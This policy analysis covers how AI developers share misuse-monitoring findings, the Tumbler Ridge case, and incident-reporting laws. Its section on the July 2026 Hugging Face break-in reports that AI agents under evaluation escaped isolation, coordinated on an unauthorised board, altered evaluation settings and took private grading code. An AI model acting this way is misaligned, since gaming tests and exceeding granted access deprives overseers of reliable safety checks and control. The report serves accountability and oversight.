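The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. These include improving monitoring systems, building profiles of attackers, preparing for incidents, testing a member's own models and training them to fix a known safety gap. A member may not use the information simply to build a better product.

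Before the agreement, the Forum held briefings on findings that members had already published, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks Anthropic had described. It also helped to notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies, which suggests that the people best placed to act on a public report can miss it.

### What the Forum has said about results

The Frontier Model Forum has reported on the agreement twice. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, it announced that members had "successfully shared" information in the three categories, ranging from security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks to better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology or computer security that could come from a student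 or an attacker. In its May brief, it called the first year's results promising and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Its executive director, Meserole (2026), also told a subcommittee of the US Congress in June that the Forum had successfully established its sharing mechanism.

The Forum did not say in either update which companies had contributed, how many items they had shared or what had improved as a result. Its statements would be true whether all six members exchanged warnings every week or one or two companies supplied nearly everything. The members fund the Forum, so it has a reason to present their cooperation favorably.

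Still, its central claim is believable. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a company loses little by warning its competitors. The Forum has a good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but that doesn't explain why it has published no totals, such as the number of items shared in each category or the number of members who contributed them.

Companies outside the Forum get less help. They include Mistral, xAI, the Chinese developers and hundreds of smaller firms that build products on other companies' models. The criminal group in Anthropic's September threat report targeted about thirty AI companies. At least two dozen of them cannot have been Forum members, so they would have had to rely on a public report or a direct warning. In February the Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers, and in May it was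 still working towards this.

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

### Governments, auditors and researchers

The Forum's channel did not include governments in May 2026, when the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them. The Forum says a developer acting alone could brief an agency on a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own attempts to make a model misbehave, and the two could informally agree on what was useful to share. It doesn't mention any briefing that took place.

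Most of what is publicly known about government institutes concerns tests. For example, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, arranged tests with Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and discussed the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

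The companies may well also tell these government institutes what they find by monitoring their users. The two sides meet regularly to discuss dangerous capabilities, so they probably also discuss how criminals are using the models, and Anthropic says that its investigators share findings with governments when relevant. But neither side has published a record of such conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes receive regular private briefings on misuse or only read the public threat reports.

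Academic researchers sometimes gain more access to a company's records by working with it. David Deming, a Harvard economist, worked with OpenAI's researchers on a study of how people use ChatGPT. The same arrangement could produce estimates of fraud or harassment. But the company has to agree to the research question, and it might be less willing to permit a study of its failures.

Auditors and other outside investigators could in principle choose their own questions and check the company's answers against its records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, described below, shows that a developer will sometimes let outsiders examine an event in detail, but it covered only that event and was not a regular audit of what the company finds by monitoring its users.

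### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers decided to ban the user. They did not refer her to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required. She later used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company discovered it only after her name became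 public, and then shared it with the police.

In June 2025, the monitoring found a worrying user and brought her to the attention of people who could act. A rule about when to share such information kept them from passing it on. Outsiders have since learned more in stages.

| Date | Who received information | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, after the shooting | Canadian police | Details of the accounts |
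| Late February 2026 | Canadian ministers, then the public | OpenAI's explanation and its new criteria for referrals |
| September and November 2026 | Readers of the magazine *Mother Jones* | Parts of the conversations, from unnamed sources |
| 8 December 2026, by court order | The public | Most of the remaining conversations |

The last of these disclosures follows a decision on 3 December in lawsuits against OpenAI by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations sealed, citing provincial privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law that protects electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled that OpenAI's reasons were not specific enough. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the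 province opposed it. The judge kept conversations about making weapons and explosives sealed, as the plaintiffs wanted.

OpenAI is also resisting a request from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for information about its policies and ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the information, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner wants to know how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, and whether those answers could influence what people do. OpenAI may have sound legal objections, and the several lawsuits it faces give it reason to be careful, but the commissioner was still waiting for the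 information ten months after the shooting.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

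O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned, including Van Rootselaar's, in time to warn the police. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had made the changes and did not get an answer.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks on the risk threshold its software uses for raising a flag. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

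In early March, Solomon told Altman that he wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should have told the police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Altman confirmed that the company was reviewing earlier cases, Solomon said in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. The number of missed referrals found would show whether Tumbler Ridge was an isolated misjudgement or one of many similar decisions.

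Canada has not yet changed its law. The government introduced Bill C-34, which covers chatbots as well as social media, on 10 June 2026, according to the law firm Torys (*Bill C-34*, 2026). A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill in early December, according to Michael Geist, a law professor who testified before it (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a new regulator to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, the RCMP. The guidelines would apply when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because the danger need not be imminent. But guidelines are weaker than a duty to notify the police, and the bill does not require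 companies to search for harmful content.

The bill would also require companies to publish data on how often they notify the police, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. This requirement may do more to inform the public than the guidelines. Soon after the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that greater openness was a better response than more reports to the police.

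People outside a company can't judge whether its threshold for reporting users to the police is sensible unless they know how many users it bans, how many it reports and how many later attack someone. Learning more about one terrible case doesn't give them those figures. Suppose a company bans 2,000 people in a year for writing about violence, and three of them go on to attack someone. If the company reports all 2,000, the police will receive those three names along with 1,997 others, many of them belonging to novelists, angry teenagers or people in distress. If it reports only the 20 who seem most dangerous, it may miss all three. The real numbers could be very different.

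OpenAI's existing statistics count the requests it receives from governments, but not the referrals it makes on its own initiative. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but didn't specify what OpenAI would publish or when.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The case is relevant even though it did not involve customers using a released product, because OpenAI held most of the evidence and an outside organisation published an analysis of it.

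In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

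METR counted the agents and assessed their motives, so it presumably had access to records of what they had written and done, which is far more than outsiders usually see. It published its conclusions within weeks and could give its own interpretation of the evidence.

According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. This was serious because a company can't rely on a safety test that the system being tested can alter. Readers of METR's August report also could not assume that it covered everything that had gone wrong in July, because even an outside investigator who makes independent judgements may depend on the company to know which records exist.

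Hugging Face, a victim of the break-in, had its own systems to examine, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the event secret. A company is under less pressure to call in investigators when it discovers a problem affecting only its own computers, or a fraud whose victims never learn which model the fraudster used.

The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, claiming that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal more records, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have.

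### What each recipient can learn

These cases involve very different kinds of disclosure, and a company could be generous with one while withholding the others.

If OpenAI had referred Van Rootselaar to the police in June 2025, the police would have received her name and some of her conversations, and might have had a chance to intervene. The public would probably not have learned of the referral, since police do not normally announce such tips. Most referrals should stay confidential, because many of the people referred will have done nothing illegal.

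METR's report and O'Leary's letter each describe a single event and explain how a particular safeguard failed. Other developers can use these explanations to check their own safeguards. For example, any company that bans users for violent content can ask whether its reviewers would have made the same decision as OpenAI's, and whether it would notice a banned user opening a second account. However, an account of one failure does not show how common such failures are.

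A periodic summary could state every six months how many users a company had flagged for violence, how many it had reported to the police and how often it had later changed its mind. After a few editions, readers could see whether the numbers were rising. No such summary has emerged from either case. The closest equivalents are the police-notification figures that Canada may one day require and the anonymised metrics that AWS reserved the right to send to the companies whose models it sells.

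### Whether private sharing is rare

Public documents suggest that developers seldom publish summaries of what their monitoring finds, but they don't show that developers seldom share such summaries privately. The six members of the Forum have exchanged at least some safety information since 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI are in contact with governments and police forces. Any of these companies, governments or police forces could be receiving regular summaries in confidence.

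The known private channels mostly carry jailbreaks, warnings about particular attackers, test results and the names of individual users, so it would be wrong to assume that developers also privately share regular summaries of what they find. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the Canadian government and the provincial privacy commissioner were among those best placed to receive such information, but both had to ask for it after the event, and the commissioner had to issue an order. If Canadian ministers had been receiving regular summaries of violent content on ChatGPT, they would probably not have needed to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to find out how the company handled it.

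That evidence covers one company and one country. The US and British institutes have closer relationships with the leading developers and may know much more. The institutes or the developers could clear up most of the uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive by publishing a list of the kinds of information they shared and how often.

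## What the law requires companies to report, and who sees it

Joining the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is voluntary, and so are most briefings to governments. But the EU, California and China require AI developers by law to report certain events to the authorities, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Outside China, these laws mostly require a report only after a specific and severe event. A much older US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material.

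| Law | In force in December 2026? | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Commitment 9 of the code of practice | Yes | Serious incidents involving an advanced model | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services, or the police or a similar authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly summary, due from 2027 |
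| New York, RAISE Act | No | The same four kinds of incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services, or the police or a similar authority in an emergency | Anonymised yearly summary, due from 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Yes | Unlawful content and illegal use | No fixed number of days | "Relevant authorities" | No required publication |
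| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Yes | Apparent abuse material that the company knows about | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC | Counts published by NCMEC and some companies |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what signatories to the code must report and when. Developers who don't sign have the same duty but can show compliance in other ways. The duty has applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

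The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

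A single death triggers the duty to report if the company has good reason to suspect that its model contributed, even indirectly. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had taken place in the EU, OpenAI might have had to report it within ten days of learning how the killer had used ChatGPT.

The AI Office must treat the reports as confidential. The code requires some companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments and safeguards, but not of their incident reports. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission does not appear to have published any account of the reports it has received.

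### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
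- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

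These thresholds are much higher than the EU's. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, and a human carried it out, so it would not have qualified.

California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face that penalty.

New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but gives companies only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

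Federal law could still override both state laws. A draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

Both states also require regular reports, whether or not an incident has occurred. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. None of these documents has to include what the company has learned by monitoring its customers.

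### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 requires providers to promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report the incident and any user misuse to the authorities.

China's reporting duty covers far more of what monitoring finds than the American and European duties do, because it applies even when nobody has been hurt. But much of the content that Chinese law prohibits is political, so a company may have to report a dissident under the same article as a fraudster. Other countries that wanted to copy the rule would also have to ask what counts as unlawful.

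The Future of Life Institute describes China's measures as a system for reporting to the government on information integrity, with no direct connection to catastrophic risks. Observers outside China can't easily tell how consistently companies comply or what the authorities do with the reports.

### Would a company have to report a rise in fraud?

Suppose a developer's monitoring shows attempted fraud rising from 3 in every 100,000 conversations in January to 6 in December. The fraudsters use the chatbot to write scam messages, and the company closes the accounts it finds. No victim loses more than a few thousand dollars.

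The developer would not have to report this in California, or in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect. Both laws cover "theft by false pretense", which includes many kinds of fraud, but only if the model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and in this example people are running the scams. If 400,000 victims each lost $3,000, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but that wouldn't make the scams reportable because they would be many separate crimes instead of a single incident. An AI agent that swindled a bank out of $2 billion on its own would be a much clearer case of a reportable incident.

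In the EU, the rise by itself would probably not trigger an incident report. A scam that took somebody's life savings might count as serious harm to property, though the Commission's chapter doesn't give a minimum amount. If it did count, the developer's report would have to include any patterns from its monitoring that it could reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The AI Office could learn about the trend this way, but only if one of the frauds did enough damage to require a report.

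Under the code, developers must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes how people have used the model and explains why its risks are acceptable. They must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. They must also update it if near misses or a change in how people use the model seriously weaken the case that its risks are acceptable.

However, the code covers "systemic" risks, which affect society on a large scale. Every company that signs it must assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to fraud, but the code defines it as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could reasonably conclude that ordinary scams fall outside the definition and leave them out of its Model Report.

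In China, the developer would apparently have to report the users it caught, since fraud is illegal. The authorities could count these reports and notice an increase. But the developer would not have to calculate a rate, and a count of reports has the same weaknesses as a count of bans.

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report the rise itself, even though the developer may be the only organisation able to see it.

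### Who can read California's incident reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. Companies submit them confidentially through a state cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state may share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The exemption doesn't prevent a company from publishing its own account of an incident.

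From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, part of an online list of reports that state agencies owe the Legislature, lists the first report as due on that date and none as filed so far. New York's first report is due a year later.

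CalMatters (2025) points out that the public will not learn from California's report which models were involved. So few companies develop models this large that if the state describes an unusual incident in any detail, people in the industry may easily guess which company was involved. To preserve anonymity, the state may publish little more than a count of incidents.

That count could well be zero, given how severe an incident has to be to count. New York's office has somewhat more freedom, because it can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That could in principle include trends in misuse, but the RAISE Act doesn't require companies to supply them.

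The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company must report an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to notify the state because nobody had been hurt, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

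The exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and only if the test was designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and that OpenAI should have reported this. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw, as the agents did, is not deception.

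Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts such reports from records requests. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that their models escaped containment, so outsiders cannot know whether this has happened at other developers.

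OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) by amending it to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company whose incident is already public has less to lose from a disclosure rule, and may gain if its competitors have to disclose their own incidents.

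### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it. NCMEC makes the reports available to the police. Companies do not have to search for the material, although many do.

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish counts of these reports, but not comparable counts for fraud. This difference seems to support the view that companies disclose more when the law requires them to report.

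Federal law requires a company to report each case to NCMEC, so the company needs a system for recording cases and can then publish a total with little extra work. But the law doesn't require it to tell the public. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI have the same duty, and none of them is known to publish a separate figure for its AI models, so the duty alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic do.

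Several other explanations are plausible. NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each company, so a company gains little by withholding its own total. Social media companies were publishing such figures long before chatbots were popular, and AI developers may have copied them. The material is also easier to count than most misuse, because software can match an uploaded image against known ones, whereas a reviewer may have to guess whether a sales email is meant to cheat anyone. Finally, reporting a large amount of this material can make a company look vigilant, while reporting a large number of frauds might only make its product look dangerous.

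Companies also publish some figures about cases they have no legal duty to report, such as Anthropic's worldwide count of banned accounts. By contrast, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have to report misuse to the Chinese authorities but are not known to publish anything about it.

The EU's Digital Services Act is better evidence that laws can produce public disclosure, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their content moderation figures under it. A law that requires a company to inform an authority probably won't have the same effect unless the authority publishes what it learns, as NCMEC does.

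Even a duty to publish would not guarantee good figures on fraud. Stein and colleagues warn that a reporting duty can give companies a reason to detect less, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

### The argument over confidential reporting

Partnership on AI objects to the shift towards "disclosing information behind closed doors". It argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. If only a regulator sees the reports, the public can't judge whether the company or the regulator responded well. Researchers can't study the incidents, and businesses that depend on the same model may not know they are at risk.

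California's lawmakers said incident reports should be confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Both reasons are convincing while an attack is still under way. Publishing a report on stolen model weights might reveal the thieves' way in before the company had closed it, or warn the thieves that the police were looking for them.

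Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The EU's code requires them to analyse the root cause of an incident, including any safeguards that failed. If a company expected its analysis to appear in the press or in a lawsuit, it would have reason to have its lawyers remove anything damaging. To reassure companies, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These arguments apply mainly to recent incidents and technical details. They are much weaker for an incident that ended a year ago, and weaker still for totals. A criminal probably couldn't use the number of fraud cases a company found in the past six months. SB 53 partly reflects this distinction by keeping individual reports confidential but requiring a public body to summarise them.

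There is little sign so far that private reports are replacing public ones, which would make Partnership on AI's concern more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing threat reports in September and October 2026, well after SB 53 took effect, and the law covers such rare and severe incidents that few of the cases in those reports would have qualified. The risk may grow if governments extend confidential reporting to ordinary misuse. A company could then answer questions about fraud by saying it had told the regulator, as OpenAI's spokesperson did about the break-in, and outsiders would need the regulator's figures to know whether fraud was getting worse.

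## Why companies seldom share

No major AI developer appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't publish misuse rates. The usual explanations draw on companies' reasons for withholding other information, statements from the Frontier Model Forum, and outsiders' ideas about the companies' incentives. Several of these explanations are good reasons to keep raw conversations or technical details private, but a summary could leave both out.

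An explanation should also account for differences between similar companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all offer consumer chatbots and answer to American courts, yet only Anthropic is known to publish a worldwide count of the accounts it bans from its AI products. A pressure that applies equally to all five can't explain that difference, though it could explain why none of them publishes a rate for fraud or hacking. Comparing what a single company does and doesn't publish helps explain those missing rates. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, but not of how many use it for fraud.

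In the table, a reason is "documented" if a company has stated it or its contracts show it, and "inferred" if others have deduced it.

| Explanation | Basis | Does it apply to totals and rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability and bad publicity | The Forum mentions liability in general terms; otherwise inferred | Yes |
| Competitive secrecy | Documented for training and cost, inferred for misuse | Partly |
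| Privacy and customer contracts | Documented | Seldom, if the numbers are large |
| Helping attackers | Documented for technical details, inferred for findings | Only to some figures |
| Antitrust law | Documented for cooperation between competitors | Hardly, if a company publishes alone |
| No common definitions | Documented for environmental figures, inferred for misuse | It makes them hard to compare |
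| Limited visibility | Documented | Yes, for some business use and most open-weight use |
| Cost | Documented in one company's refusal to take part in the index | More to rates than to counts |
| Little reward | Inferred | Yes |

### What companies and experts have said

Companies gave some of their reasons for not sharing information when they responded to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the index's 100 indicators, calling the information "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Anthropic missed 31 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources that go into a model, so many of these answers probably concerned training data and computing power.

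Google acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 30 indicators, and in some cases it gave more specific reasons.

| What Google withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and their sources | Someone could use the information to corrupt the data |
| Computing power and model design | Competitors could learn trade secrets or reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
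| Total cost of development | This is highly confidential business information |
| Some information on the main distribution channels and on effects after release | These are complicated to measure |

Only the last of these reasons concerns what happens after release, and it is about how hard that is to measure, not about secrecy. None of them explains why Google doesn't publish the number of Gemini accounts it closes for fraud.

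NIST collected a wider range of views for its March 2026 report on monitoring, in which Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme.

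The resulting list of barriers is useful, but it doesn't come from a survey of AI developers. About 84 of the participants in the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. NIST kept speakers anonymous and worked from notes instead of recordings, so readers can't tell whether a remark about companies' motives came from someone who works at one. NIST also mainly asked what makes monitoring difficult, and only some of the answers concern sharing the results.

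The three main accounts of these barriers all blame poor incentives, but they are not independent of one another. Kevin Klyman is an author of both the NIST report and the 2025 index, and Jacob Pratt, who co-wrote Partnership on AI's first review, commented on a draft of the NIST report. The NIST report also cites that review and the 2024 index in its passage on why companies don't share information.

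### Legal liability and bad publicity

A company that publishes a finding shows that it knew about a problem. A victim's lawyer can use the finding to argue that the company should have done more, and a journalist can turn it into a headline. California, for instance, claims in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in that the attack was foreseeable. That claim would be easier to make if OpenAI had already published examples of its agents behaving similarly.

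The Frontier Model Forum warns that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". It adds that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to file an official report. The argument makes sense, but the Forum gives no example of a company that withheld a finding for any of these reasons, and its members would benefit from the legal protections it recommends. The duty to report is also a weak reason to withhold a summary of ordinary fraud, because the American and European reporting laws mostly cover much more severe events.

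Companies may be wary of publishing bad news. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published test results on what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published those results at launch. They suggest that good results help to sell a model, while publishing risks could invite lawsuits from people the model harms. This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because the tests took place before release. Companies might also avoid publishing bad results even if nobody could sue them.

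Withholding its findings gives a company only limited legal protection, because a court can order it to hand over its records. OpenAI did not publish the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations, but it was still sued, and a judge has ordered the release of most of the conversations that remained sealed. A company that publishes its findings can at least explain them in its own words and show how it responded.

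Legal risk also fails to explain why OpenAI published an estimate of suicidal intent but not of fraud. The suicidal intent estimate must be among the most legally sensitive figures the company holds. A fraud estimate would probably do little to help a scam victim in court, because the victim would still have to show which model wrote the message. Fear of bad publicity is a more convincing reason to withhold the fraud estimate.

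### Competitive secrecy

Figures on how people use a chatbot can be valuable to the developer's competitors. If a company reported that its customers in the legal industry had doubled their usage in six months, rivals would know to target that industry. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that developers may keep usage data private for this reason, and one participant in NIST's workshops said that "much relevant information is proprietary".

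Anthropic's behaviour shows that this concern has limits. Although the company gave competitive advantage as its reason for withholding information on 27 indicators, it has published detailed studies of the work people do with Claude. *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, says Anthropic did this without compromising its competitive position. It offers no measurement to support this, and Anthropic could choose which figures to release. But since Anthropic has continued to publish these studies, it presumably doesn't think they do it much competitive harm.

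Misuse rates would reveal less about a company's commercial strategy. Knowing that 3 in every 100,000 of Claude's conversations involved attempted fraud wouldn't help Google build a better model or find new customers. Google's sales staff might quote the figure to a bank choosing between the two companies, but that would hurt Anthropic through bad publicity rather than the loss of a trade secret.

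The need to keep monitoring methods secret is a better reason to withhold some case studies. A detailed account of how a company caught a criminal group could reveal features of its monitoring system that took years to develop. But the company can leave out those features and still describe what the criminals did, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their threat reports.

### Privacy and customer contracts

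Users may tell a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a plan for a new business. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that records of these conversations may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Promises to business customers may also prevent it from describing how they use its models. Removing names doesn't always solve the problem. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite warns that timestamps and details of what an AI agent did could help an outsider identify its user.

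These are good reasons to withhold raw conversations but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. If a company says it closed 4,200 accounts for fraud in six months, nobody can tell from that number whose accounts they were.

Small numbers need more care. If a company reports closing two accounts in Malta for sharing extremist material, people who know one of the users might guess who it was. The company could avoid this by combining Malta with other countries or by reporting only "fewer than 20". Anthropic's Clio system similarly discards topics that come from too few users.

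Another method, differential privacy, adds a small random error to each published number so that the result would be almost as likely whether or not any particular person was in the data. A typical error of about three accounts makes no practical difference to a total of 4,200 but makes a total of two almost useless. Pratt and Tanjaya note that nobody has settled how to apply this method to information about deployed models.

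Contracts can be a more serious obstacle than privacy. If a contract bars the developer from looking at a customer's data, the developer cannot count the cases of misuse. Another contract might allow monitoring for security but forbid other uses of the results. Such contracts explain why IBM has so little to report about its customers, but not why a company publishes no figures for its own consumer chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI also make privacy promises, yet they have published rates for sensitive conversations.

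One company that refused to take part in the 2025 index said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells mainly to other businesses. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to other businesses, and they received the three highest scores.

### Helping attackers

A fraudster who knows which words or patterns trigger a warning can avoid them. Companies therefore have good reason not to publish the exact rules their classifiers follow, or a working jailbreak before they have fixed it. Google gave a related reason for withholding figures on computing power, telling the index's researchers that the figures, combined with other details, could help "bad actors" learn about its approach.

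A criminal would learn far more from the threat reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already publish than from a total, such as the number of accounts closed for fraud. The companies can limit what the reports reveal to criminals by choosing cases in which they have already stopped the attack, but they could also make a total less useful to criminals by delaying its release by six months.

Some figures could still help attackers, especially in combination. In the earlier example of a growing company, 2,000 users were fraudsters in the first year and the company banned 500 of them. If it published both numbers, anyone could calculate that it caught only a quarter. If a rival's figures showed that it caught 60%, some fraudsters would move to the first company. Both companies might therefore prefer to publish only the rate or only the number of bans.

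This risk is real but probably small. Fraudsters can already find out how good a company's defences are by opening a few accounts and seeing how long they last. The same calculation would help customers and regulators see which companies need better defences, and a company with weak monitoring may worry more about that than about fraudsters.

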